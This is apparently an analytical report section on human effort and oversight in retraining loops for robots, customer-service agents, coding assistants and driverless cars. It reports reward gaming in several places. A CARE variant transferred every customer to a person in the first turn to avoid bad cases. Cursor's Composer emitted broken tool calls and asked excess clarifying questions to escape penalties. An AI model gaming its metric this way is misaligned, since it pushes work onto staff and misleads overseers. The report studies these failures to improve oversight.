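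On a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Some of the gain may come from having more human data, because in successful training attempts the person had performed about 44 actions for ThriftyDAgger and 20 for each of the others. ThriftyDAgger interrupted her less often than SafeDAgger but kept her longer, so by the burden formula it was easier on her only if each switch counted as more than about eight steps. The formula leaves out the time an HG-DAgger supervisor spends just watching.

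A second experiment does include it. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With HG-DAgger they had to watch all three, and with the other methods they played a memory card game until a robot signaled for help.

| Method | Who decides | Tasks completed | Takeovers | Human actions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | no game |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 |
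| LazyDAgger | Robot | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 |

SafeDAgger interrupted people twice as often as they would have chosen to step in, and the robots got less done. Letting the robot decide when to ask for help was therefore better than having a person watch it constantly, but only when the robot asked at good moments.

Liu, Dass and colleagues (*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, 2023) tried to improve the timing of takeovers by training a monitor on people's past ones. The monitor treats the moments just before each takeover as examples of failure. While the robot works, it simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and calls a person if those futures look unfamiliar or resemble the failures. In the third round, with similar numbers of takeovers, a person and a real robot arm together packed coffee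 pods successfully 92.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% with ThriftyDAgger. For gear assembly, the figures were 82.9% and 70.0%.

ThriftyDAgger raised false alarms at routine moments such as grasping and releasing, where its models disagree because several actions are equally good. Its risk estimates also produced false alarms early in a task and missed failures towards the end. Each team's method did best in the comparison that team ran, which is a reason to discount both gains somewhat.

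The new monitor has a drawback too, because someone has to watch the whole first round to supply the examples. Only one person took part per task, so the monitor may have learned that person's habits. It was still far from reproducing the person's judgment, since both flagged only 21–32% of the moments that either one flagged.

### How good the corrections are

Many of these methods assume that people act correctly after taking over. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this assumption in 24 runs, with eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers judged each action with a fully trained reference model that estimates how promising a situation is.

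People usually took over after the robot's progress had stalled or gone backwards for a while. The robot's action at the moment of takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times. This is a problem for a monitor that learns from the moments before a takeover, because the mistake that caused the trouble may have come much earlier.

The corrections were also worse than full demonstrations by the same kind of person. Some followed a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. A model that copied them strictly could end up mixing the two strategies. Q-OIL instead gives the robot a bonus for actions that people took during takeovers, while task success remains the final measure. *ROVE* (2026) reports that corrections are a particular problem with humanoid robots, which are hard to control remotely, especially during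 a takeover.

A retraining loop that stores a person's correction as the right answer runs the same risk. It should also store the outcome of the case, so that a later check can remove corrections that did not work.

### Dividing a few people among many robots

When robots outnumber supervisors, someone has to choose which robot gets help. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot a priority score. A free supervisor goes to the unattended robot with the highest score and stays for a minimum time. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if supervisors are free.

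Their preferred rule sends people first to stuck robots that need a physical reset, then to robots in unfamiliar situations, then to robots likely to get stuck. At the very start it ignores stuck robots, so that people spend their time teaching the model, which would otherwise soon fail again.

To compare rules they define the return on human effort:

return = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

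Here M is the number of people, N is the number of robots, and the reward in the experiments is one point per completed task. If 10 people supervise 100 robots that complete 900 tasks with 299 units of help, the return is 0.1 × 900/(1 + 299), or 0.3. If the robots complete the same 900 tasks with 149 units of help under a better rule, the return is 0.6. The measure deducts nothing for damage, so a robot that breaks something scores the same as one that stops safely if both take equally long to reset.

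In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the preferred rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. With a single supervisor, robots got stuck faster than one person could reset them. On the two walking tasks, 25 and 50 supervisors produced very similar numbers of successes, and 10 supervisors gave the highest return.

Robots did not always learn the most under the preferred rule for assigning help. After training, the researchers ran the robots for another 10,000 steps with no help except resets. In a task where a robot hand turns a cube, the robots completed 7,360 turns when help during training had gone to random members of the fleet, compared with 6,033 under the preferred rule. The best way to assign help may therefore depend on whether a company wants to rescue current tasks or reduce later failures.

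The supervisors in these simulations were trained programs, all equally good and able to switch between robots instantly. When two people supervised four real arms pushing blocks, the preferred rule did only slightly better than the alternatives. People choose arbitrarily between equally good moves, so the robots' uncertainty was a less reliable sign that they needed help.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), people take over from robots only at the start. After that, they mark each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, but never demonstrate a correction. When a robot fails, the software looks for successful attempts, often by other robots, that passed through a similar situation, and trains on those parts more often. With 96 robots, the success rate for packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training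 data.

In this method, people confirm failures but don't correct them. This takes less time and skill than taking over, but they still have to judge every attempt and reset afterward, so the work grows with the number of robots. The method also requires that some robot has succeeded in a similar situation. If none has, a person has to demonstrate what to do.

### REVOLVE and its 95% saving in human effort

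*REVOLVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces most human takeovers with a program. A learned model controls a robot arm, and a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, monitors each attempt. When the vision-language model classifies an attempt as failing, a conventional control program locates the objects, finishes the task and resets the table. The learned model then trains on its own successes and the program's corrections.

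Average success on four tasks, including pouring water and sorting workpieces, rose from 40% in the first iteration to 58.5% in the fifth, a gain of 18.5 percentage points (reported as 18.5%). Under a comparison scheme run by people, average success rose from 33% to 45%, so about half of the final gap between the two existed before any retraining.

Collecting data over 400 attempts took 8.89 hours of human effort in the comparison scheme and 0.50 hours with REVOLVE, a reduction of 94.4%. Over 400 test runs, human effort fell by 95.1%, from 2.67 hours to 0.13, or from 24 seconds per test to about one second.

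People checked the results, although one second is hardly enough time to check one. The automated judge was wrong 28% of the time at first and still wrong 19.5% of the time by the end. To improve it, the system stores scenes in which a person disagreed with the verdict and shows the judge similar ones later. The 95% figure probably leaves out this checking and does not appear to include preparation. For each new task, an experimenter verifies a control program drafted by a language model, and people refine the reset procedure by hand. REVOLVE therefore has a human on the loop in the sense used here, although the paper calls it a closed loop.

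The method also depends on a program that can already complete the task from wherever the robot failed. Liu and colleagues concede that people still lead data collection for more complex tasks. Such savings are hard to compare between papers. *BEE* (2026), another study of robots that learn from takeovers, warns that the takeover rates it lists for different methods are not directly comparable, even though every method was allowed the same amount of robot data.

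### How Recova turns a rescue into a skill

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses people only for failures the robot can't yet handle. The system has one model for the task and another for recoveries, which restore a scene so that the task can continue.

Suppose a ring has caught on the tip of a peg. A vision-language model checks the scene every ten seconds and describes the recovery needed, such as "push the stuck ring down". If the robot has already trained on that instruction, the recovery model has 50 seconds to try it, and the vision-language model checks the result. If the instruction is new or the attempt fails, an operator performs the recovery by remote control. The system stores the operator's movements under the instruction and trains the recovery model on them after the round. Once the instruction is on the list of learned skills, the robot tries it alone the next time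 a ring sticks.

The system also labels whether a robot has disturbed the scene or only stopped, which is a simple form of attribution. The operator can correct this label before the system saves it. If the robot has only stopped, she demonstrates the task itself, and her example goes to the task model.

Takeovers became less frequent from round to round, but the evidence is weak. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. If the true rate in the fourth round had still been one in four, there would have been about a 13% chance of seeing no takeovers in seven episodes.

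The larger test covered four tasks with 20 trials each. The original task model succeeded in 23.8% of trials. Retraining it on successful attempts and human demonstrations raised this to 77.5%. Allowing the robot to use its recovery skills raised it to 87.5%, or eight more successes in the 80 trials. So most of the improvement came from retraining, which made failures rarer.

One operator supervised four robot stations at once. In a 14-minute session, she controlled robots for 11% of the stations' combined time, or about six minutes, so she was at the controls for roughly 44% of the session. At that rate, nine stations would take up all her time and leave no spare time for requests that arrive together.

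### What carries over to other models

The robots had advantages that many deployed models lack. A dropped ring is visible within seconds, whereas warehouse staff learn of a misread postcode when the parcel reaches the wrong depot. A monitor that looks for stalled progress would miss silent failures such as the one involving the redesigned label. Most of the robots could also try again after a reset. Liu and colleagues point out that mistakes in their tasks were fairly easy to recover from, which is less true of a wrongly refused loan or a driving error in traffic.

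The argument for DAgger is weaker in the warehouse. One misread label does not make the next one harder to read, so errors don't build up as they do over a robot's movements. Collecting corrections on the cases the current model gets wrong still makes sense. The argument applies better to software agents that carry out long tasks, where an early mistake affects the steps that follow.

The findings on people's time should transfer more easily, because they depend less on the machine. A sorter who has to stop other work for each doubtful parcel loses time switching tasks, much like the switching time in ThriftyDAgger's formula, and sending her ten parcels together would reduce that loss. A company that reports how much human work its loop saves should also include the hours people spend on preparation and on checking the automated judge.

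A falling number of takeovers is harder to interpret outside the laboratory. In Recova an operator could see the robots and step in at any time, so fewer takeovers probably meant fewer failures. In the warehouse the number would also fall if the model became more confident in its wrong readings and stopped referring them to the sorters. The sorters could check for this by reading a random sample of the parcels that the model did not refer to them.

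## Company deployments and what practitioners report

There is much less published evidence about the people in companies' retraining loops than about those in laboratory studies, where researchers can count every takeover. The evidence from companies consists of interviews, code review records, and engineers' written accounts of their own companies' systems.

### Engineers and reviewers at work

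*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 engineers who keep models running in products such as chatbots, self-driving cars and financial software. It describes their job as a continual cycle in which they collect and label data, run experiments to improve the model, evaluate it through several stages of deployment, and watch for drops in performance. These are roughly the steps of a retraining loop, and engineers are responsible for all of them.

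Shankar and colleagues conclude that success depends on velocity, validation and versioning, which roughly mean trying changes quickly, catching bad ones early and keeping track of old versions.

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later paper from the same study, reports that the main themes had emerged by the sixteenth interview, so the researchers had probably heard about the main kinds of practice. But 18 people are too few to show how common it is for a person to start a retraining round, approve a release or ignore an alert.

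Code review has better records of how much work reaches people. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague usually reads it before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output as merged pull requests per engineer per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

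Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer gained experience, but it approached double only in the tenth month. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and a growing share of the human reviews were approvals without comment. In the queue model used earlier, a team busy 80% of the time would fall further behind every day if its work doubled. Here the backlog did not stop the company, apparently because people reviewed fewer changes and commented less on them.

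The rates of reversed changes and later fixes both stayed flat. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the comments people no longer write had prevented few serious faults. Some faults may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues are cautious about the size of the gain because the company was an unusually favourable place to try this, with no limits on AI use, and because developers chose when to start.

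*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar tendency in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people cause it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

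The same could happen at a release gate. If the warehouse's loop starts producing two models a week instead of one, the same engineer can still approve both, and every model will have a human approval on record, however briefly she looked at it.

### How CARE confirms a failure

The most detailed account of a retraining loop in live use comes from Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. The paper, *CARE*, describes a model that handles complaints about late, missing or cold meals in seven regions. The model can look up orders, arrange refunds and transfer customers to human staff. Keeta wanted it to replace GPT-5.4, a commercial model that cost more to run.

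The first version learned by imitating past conversations. It then served some customers while GPT-5.4 served the rest. After that, the model was retrained on its own failures in five rounds. Software confirms the failures and prepares the training data, so people supervise the process rather than carry out its steps.

An outside language model confirms failures, so the model in training never evaluates itself. The outside model first reads the completed conversations and ranks them by how suspicious they look. A low customer rating or a long conversation can raise the score, but a conversation is a strong candidate only if its record shows the fault.

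The system doesn't have the resources to examine every suspicious conversation in depth, so it selects the strongest candidates, some borderline ones, and a sample of conversations with low scores or from rare categories. If it selected only the strongest candidates, it would keep finding the kinds of failure that had already been identified.

The judging model receives the conversation, the tool results, the order records and the company's rules. It doesn't receive earlier quality scores, the name of the model that served the customer, or information about which experiment the conversation belonged to. These could bias it toward repeating an earlier verdict or finding more faults in a version with a bad reputation.

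An analyst (also software) then writes up what the customer wanted, what the agent did and which rule it may have broken, with a reference to the record for every claim. A separate reviewer challenges this analysis and can send it back. Each case ends in one of four states:

- **Bad:** the reviewer confirms a failure, and a final check finds the evidence complete.
- **Expected:** the agent behaved as the rules require, even if the customer was unhappy.
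- **Inconclusive:** the evidence does not settle the matter.
- **Failed:** the review itself broke down, for example because of a software fault.

Only bad cases can lead to training. People may look at cases that the software cannot confirm. Bad and expected cases also become examples for improving the first ranking, but inconclusive cases and failed reviews do not. If the system counted failed reviews as good conversations, every breakdown of the reviewing software would train it to treat faulty conversations as safe.

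Separating the analyst from the reviewer helps less if both rely on the same outside model, because its errors can affect both.

### Two customers in Saudi Arabia

Jiang and colleagues follow two refund requests through this process. In one, a customer had cancelled an order because the driver was late. The agent never said whether the refund was on its way, and it displayed an order from a different restaurant. The inspection concluded that the agent had acted correctly, although the exchange looks like a clear failure. The agent's look-up tool had not identified the order, and in that case the rules only allow the agent to ask the customer to choose one. The displayed order was just the first suggestion. Reaching this conclusion took 26 minutes because the reviewer rejected the first analysis.

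The second customer had paid for an order that was never confirmed. The customer named the restaurant, but the agent reported on a three-day-old order from another one. When the customer objected, the agent acknowledged the mistake but displayed the same order again. The customer clicked to confirm that order and reached a human specialist before anyone had checked the right one. The inspection confirmed this as a bad case in 18.5 minutes.

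It is much harder to say what should change. The agent ignored a plain correction, but the look-up tool had also kept returning the old order. CARE's attribution step has to decide between the two, and the paper doesn't report what it decided. A confirmed failure can have any of five causes:

| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| The model's own decision | Use the case for training |
| Faulty business rules or instructions | Rewrite them |
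| A tool or the surrounding software | Repair it |
| A mistake by the inspection | Correct the inspection and discard the verdict |
| An infrastructure fault, such as a timeout | Restore the service and record no verdict |

Where possible, the system replays the conversation, changing one component at a time. If it still can't isolate the cause, it holds the case back from training. If the earliest fault lies in a tool, the case goes to the tool's owners even when the model made mistakes later, because those mistakes were based on wrong information. In the second customer's case, that rule could send the whole conversation to the engineers, although the model clearly has something to learn from it too.

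### From a bad case to a new version

When a failure is the model's fault, the system finds the first wrong decision and removes everything after it. Another language model then writes the smallest possible correction, using only information available to the agent at that moment. For example, if the order record said only "not picked up" and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food, the correction may remove that claim. It may not add the order's true status if that became available only later, because training on such a correction would teach the model to guess.

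An independent check then tests whether the correction fixes the fault and follows the rules that applied that day. Keeta changes its rules often, so one training set contains examples from several versions. The model always receives the current rules in its input, and the aim is to teach it to follow whichever version it receives. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether this works better than training on the latest rules alone.

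During training, the model writes a new answer at the point where it went wrong. A frozen copy of the model, which is also given the diagnosis and the correction, assesses that answer piece by piece, and the training moves the model towards what the copy would have written. The last round used only 280 corrections. The team limits how many near-identical corrections it keeps so that common complaints don't dominate.

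The release gate begins with 559 simulated conversations based on the current rules. One program plays the customer and another keeps the order records, so a refund counts only if the simulated system actually paid it. The inspection process then examines the same conversations for bad cases. The two results form one score:

score = (percentage of simulations passed + 100 − percentage of bad cases) / 2

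A new version must score at least as well as the current one. It then serves real customers alongside GPT-5.4 for comparison, and a person has to approve its promotion.

### Five rounds of results

| Version | Service began | Simulations passed | Bad cases | Score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 30 July | 93.0% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
| Round 1 | 11 August | 93.1% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.0 |
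| Round 2 | 18 August | 94.6% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.9 |
| Round 3 | 27 August | 95.3% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.1 |
| Round 4 | 10 September | 95.2% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.3 |
| Round 5 | 5 October | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | | 96.8% | 4.60% | 96.10 | |

Almost all of the fall in bad cases came in the first and last rounds. In the last round, bad cases fell from about 23 to 11 of the 559 conversations, but the model also passed about six fewer simulations. The score gives failed simulations and bad cases equal weight. A failed simulation usually means that the agent skipped a required step, did something forbidden or left the problem unsolved, while a bad case may be only a tactless reply. The person who approves the release therefore has good reason to read the newly failed simulations as well as the score.

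The team tried four variants of the training method in the last round and kept the one with the best score. All four had fewer bad cases than the previous version, so picking the best one explains little of the improvement. But two passed so many fewer simulations that their scores fell below the previous version's 95.53, and the gate would have stopped them.

Customer satisfaction is the share of ratings with four or five stars. Neither of the last two differences from GPT-5.4 is statistically significant, so it is fair to conclude that the new model reached parity. After the first round, the gap widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points even though the score improved, but this may have been chance because there were few ratings in the early periods. Still, the first three retrained versions all served customers while trailing GPT-5.4. Whoever approved them presumably accepted a temporary gap, but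 the paper doesn't explain why.

The new versions entered service after 12, 7, 9, 14 and 25 days. Successful loops may slow down like this as the easy failures run out, or the team may have been busy. Without a record of how much of each round was human work, we can't tell whether people limited how fast the loop could run.

Engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions, so the improvement over time is not due to the model alone. The comparisons with GPT-5.4 avoid this problem because each software change applied to both models at the same time.

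### The model that handed everyone over

CARE's most telling failure came in a test of other training methods. Jiang and colleagues started from the round 4 version and used the same 280 corrections for direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model to prefer each correction to the original mistake. The resulting model had bad cases in only 1.88% of the simulated conversations, slightly fewer than the version Keeta later deployed.

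It achieved this by transferring customers to a person in the first turn, which left it very few chances to break a rule. It passed only 15.1% of the simulations, compared with 95.2% before the training, and its score fell to 56.6. If the gate had counted only bad cases, this model would have beaten the one that Keeta deployed.

The credit-checking loop and the car that hardly moved relied on similar workarounds, but in customer service the workaround sends cases to the people who are supposed to handle only the difficult ones. If a company receives 1,000 complaints a day and each takes a person ten minutes, transferring all of them creates about 167 hours of work a day, enough for 21 people on eight-hour shifts, and the rate of bad cases doesn't reflect any of that work.

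A retraining loop that can hand cases over should therefore count needless handovers as failures. CARE's simulations do this indirectly, because the agent passes only if it completes the required steps and reaches the right result. Keeta also monitors how often the model transfers real customers, but the paper gives no figures. The transfer rate also matters for the satisfaction result, because Keeta measures satisfaction on conversations that the agent handled. If those conversations exclude transferred customers, a model could improve its rating by transferring the customers most likely to be unhappy.

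Another method, training the model to copy the corrections directly, failed more obviously. The model called its tools without stopping, and a test with a single conversation was enough to reject it. Catching a failure like that doesn't require a person. The mass transfers would have been easier to miss, because each transfer is acceptable on its own.

### What CARE does not report

CARE doesn't report how often its attributions are right. In AskALCF, software still disagreed with the reference diagnoses on 23% of the held-out answers. If CARE's attributions were wrong at that rate, about 65 of the 280 corrections in the last round would have been attributed to the wrong cause. The later checks should remove some of these, since they recheck whether the model was at fault, but nobody has measured how many.

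The paper also does not compare the inspection's verdicts with those of people who speak the customers' languages. Jiang and colleagues describe the rate of bad cases as conservative, because failures that the inspection overlooks do not count. For example, if 6% of conversations are faulty and the inspection confirms a third of them, the reported rate is 2%. The same process picks the failures for training and counts them in the release test, so a kind of failure that it can't recognise may persist through every round without affecting the rate. The simulations could reveal such a failure if it changes the outcome for the customer, but probably not if the fault is rude or clumsy Arabic.

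For this report, the paper's most important omission is the amount of human work CARE requires. A company that wanted to copy CARE could not tell from the paper how many people it would need. People may review unconfirmed cases, and they repair tools, revise business rules and approve releases, but the paper doesn't give hours for any of these tasks. It also doesn't report how many cases went to people or whether an approver ever refused a version. Replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost of serving each order by 70.5%, but this calculation leaves out research and any extra operations staff.

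### NVIDIA and the other 453 complaints

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which people did much more of the sorting. NVIDIA's internal assistant answers employees' questions about subjects such as benefits, company policy and the cafeteria menu. It sends each question to a specialised part of the system and rephrases it to search the company's documents.

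Over three months, employees gave 729 answers a thumbs-up and 495 a thumbs-down. They asked about 2,000 questions a week, so fewer than 5% of the answers were rated, and people are more likely to rate an answer when they dislike it. The thumbs-down ratings are therefore a poor measure of how often the assistant fails.

The team repaired two kinds of failure. In 26 complaints, the system had sent a question to the wrong part of itself. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the calendar of public holidays. Other complaints came from bad rephrasing, often of company jargon. Staff found ten of these rephrasing errors in the 250 complaints they read. The paper estimates 16 among all 495, although ten in 250 would imply about 20. With either figure, the two repairs addressed only about 9% of the complaints.

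The paper labels the remaining 453 complaints "other errors". It lists possible causes, including searches that miss a relevant document, invented facts and incorrect citations, but doesn't count any of them. It recommends more work on searching and writing answers, and leaves automatic error sorting for later. Some employees may also have disliked a correct answer. These complaints are better treated as unresolved and undiagnosed than as failures that retraining could not fix.

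Sorting complaints takes expert time. Shukla and colleagues found that reading 250 complaints by hand was unworkable at scale. In the conference version of *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2026) add that manual review slowed the loop substantially. Employees often couldn't say why an answer had failed, so someone had to work out the reason before the case was useful for training.

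A language model helped identify the routing errors, but the two versions of the paper describe its work differently. In the 2025 version, it flagged 140 questions, of which only 32 had been misrouted. That would make 77% of its flags false, so a person would still have had to check them. In the 2026 version, the language model itself picked the 32 from 140 candidates. Both versions say it detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 description.

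The repairs also did not make the router more accurate than the much larger model it replaced. Both were right 96% of the time, though the retrained router took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. The data consisted of 729 approved examples and 32 corrections, so a router that got every approved example right and every correction wrong would also score about 96%. The team removed duplicates before testing, so the real proportions may differ. After retraining, the router did send the question about vacation days in Canada to the right place.

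Accuracy for rephrasing rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, but a language model had generated the test questions from four examples. Neither result shows whether employees complained less.

### Cursor's rounds of a few hours

The code editor Cursor retrains its model far more often because it has no step for confirming individual failures. The model learns from what programmers do with its suggestions.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how this works for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The company uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens behaviour that earns a numerical reward. In a simplified version, Tab earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it shows none. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

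0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to make the suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. This resembles Chow's rule, except that the model stays silent instead of handing the case to a person.

Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so for the same amount of use, people accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to reject. The total matters because a model could also raise its acceptance rate by showing only the most obvious suggestions.

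In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the same approach in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is a model that carries out larger programming tasks, and the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for serious regressions. If the results are good, the company releases the new version. The post does not say whether a person looks at the results first, but at that pace any approval would have to be quick.

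The retrained model did modestly better in a comparison on live users. Its edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor can accept the risk of testing on live users because a programmer is usually there to reject a bad edit. In the warehouse, by contrast, a five-hour loop could release several more models before a depot reported the first wrong postcode.

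The main work left to people is deciding what to reward and noticing when the reward encourages the wrong behavior. Cursor's model Composer has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls, so these calls could never earn a negative reward. The model learned to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Staff fixed this by counting broken calls as bad results.

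The other problem was harder to spot. Composer was rewarded partly for the quality of its edits and was not penalized for code it did not write, so it began to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is often right, as is transferring a customer, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Staff changed the reward after monitoring revealed the decline.

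Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with, because they want their work done and react when it isn't. That is plausible for a model that gives useless answers, but the clarifying questions came from training on live users, and only monitoring a separate figure, the rate of edits, exposed them. The post doesn't give the number of versions Cursor released before then. If staff had checked the rate weekly, the loop could have completed more than 30 rounds between checks. A loop this fast therefore needs an automatic alarm on such figures and someone who can stop the loop when the alarm goes off.

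## Driving fleets and the failures that retraining did not fix

Companies that run driverless cars put more checks between a failure and a new release than Cursor does, because nobody can undo a car's turn into oncoming traffic the way a Cursor user can reject a bad edit. These companies must also report safety defects to regulators, and the reports show who decided what and on which day.

### From the road to a new release

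Engineers often call a driving fleet's retraining loop a data flywheel. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes one that looks for both wrong predictions and labelling errors, and sends them for relabelling before the company retrains the model.

A car records much more than it can easily send to the company, so engineers can install on-board triggers, which are rules that save a recording when something notable happens, such as hard braking or the driver grabbing the wheel. These triggers only select recordings and don't start a retraining round. They are likely to miss mistakes that involve no sudden movement. For example, a car that slows for a stopped school bus and then rolls gently past it may never brake hard enough to trigger saving the video.

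Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated critic that looks for such mistakes in the millions of miles the company's robotaxis drive each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. It flags anything from traffic offences to uncomfortable braking. Waymo built it partly so that the driving model would not evaluate its own driving. Waymo then trains the model on the flagged cases in a closed-loop simulation.

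A separate system in the car also checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. It can enforce a rule about school buses only if something has detected that the bus's lights are flashing.

People still work at several points in these pipelines. Models draft many of the labels, and experts verify difficult scenes, such as those with bad weather or vehicles hiding one another. At Waymo, the Critic frees engineers to work on the most complex cases. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, describes how engineers diagnose a fault, a Field Safety Committee orders the urgent fix, and a Safety Board decides whether to hold a recall. The fix had to pass validation before it reached the cars in stages over 12 days.

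Abbaspour and colleagues report mostly on the scale of Tesla's loop, which had taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. In supervised driving, the customer sits behind the wheel and is supposed to correct the car, which Waymo's passengers don't do. Tesla drivers' takeovers could mark failures for retraining much as a robot supervisor's do, but the mileage doesn't show how many recordings people review or who approves a release.

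### Which part of a record needs correcting

*DriveFoundry* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, gives people a more precise task. When the model fails, a reviewer decides which part of the training record is wrong. Each record has three main parts: the facts of a scene, the manoeuvres the car could have chosen, and an assessment of each manoeuvre's safety, comfort, efficiency, legality and adherence to the route.

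The paper divides the loss from a bad decision into two gaps:

loss = (best allowed manoeuvre − best manoeuvre considered) + (best manoeuvre considered − manoeuvre chosen)

Each term is the value of that manoeuvre for the rest of the drive. Suppose waiting behind a bus is worth 10, the best option the car considered is worth 7, and the option it chose is worth 4. The gap between 10 and 7 arose because the car never considered waiting, so the remedy is to add waiting to the training examples. The gap between 7 and 4 arose because the car ranked its own options badly, so the remedy is to correct the assessments. If the car thought an illegal manoeuvre was allowed, the reviewer checks the scene facts and the rules instead.

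This attributes a failure more precisely than deciding whether the model or a tool is to blame. Corrections can change the stored record, the rules, or the model that drafts future labels. Changing the labelling model saves the most work, but a reviewer's mistake in doing so can affect every label the model drafts afterwards.

Xiaomi's experiments test the annotations and the model's use of computing time, so they don't measure what the human review contributes. One result does show how well the model can perform after training on targeted data. Two versions of the model were each trained on 20,000 new examples of a difficult situation, then tested on 200 clips in which the car had to change lanes early for roadworks. The version trained to link causes to decisions passed 84.5% of the clips and failed the remaining 31, while the other version passed 60.5%.

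### Three decisions about a known failure

Once a company learns of a fault in its fleet, people have to accept that the failure is real, decide whether to restrict where or when the cars drive, and declare the fault repaired. In three Waymo cases, these decisions came at very different times. All three cases led to a recall, which for software means a formal defect report and an update or a change to how the cars operate, without a visit to a workshop.

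| Fault | Vehicles | Accepted as real | Driving restricted | Declared repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | October 2025 | Waymo refused | 17 November 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Final remedy still in development in May |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 3,871 | April 2026 | April, and again on 19 May 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

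The recall reports describe software changes but not whether Waymo retrained a model or rewrote rules, so they are better evidence about how people confirm and close a failure than about retraining.

### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars broke this law because a software update contained a regression that the release gate missed. The software had long included features that keep a car from blocking buses. The update, dated 20 August 2025, reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the software could classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on.

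Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule, and the last car received it on 17 November. Of the 56 days from the first known case to the completed update, 38 passed before the committee's decision, though engineers were developing the fix during that time.

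Outsiders confirmed the failure separately. An Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo driving around a school bus in September, as Michigan Public (2025) reported, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. NHTSA judged that earlier incidents were likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district to review video from its own buses. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The bus cameras, like the warehouse's delivery records, did not depend on the system being checked.

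The update stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the district wrote on 20 November that five incidents had occurred that month after Waymo's updates. Some of those cars may not have received the fix yet. But another violation followed on 1 December, and a district official told Fox Business that it showed the changes had not solved the problem (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*).

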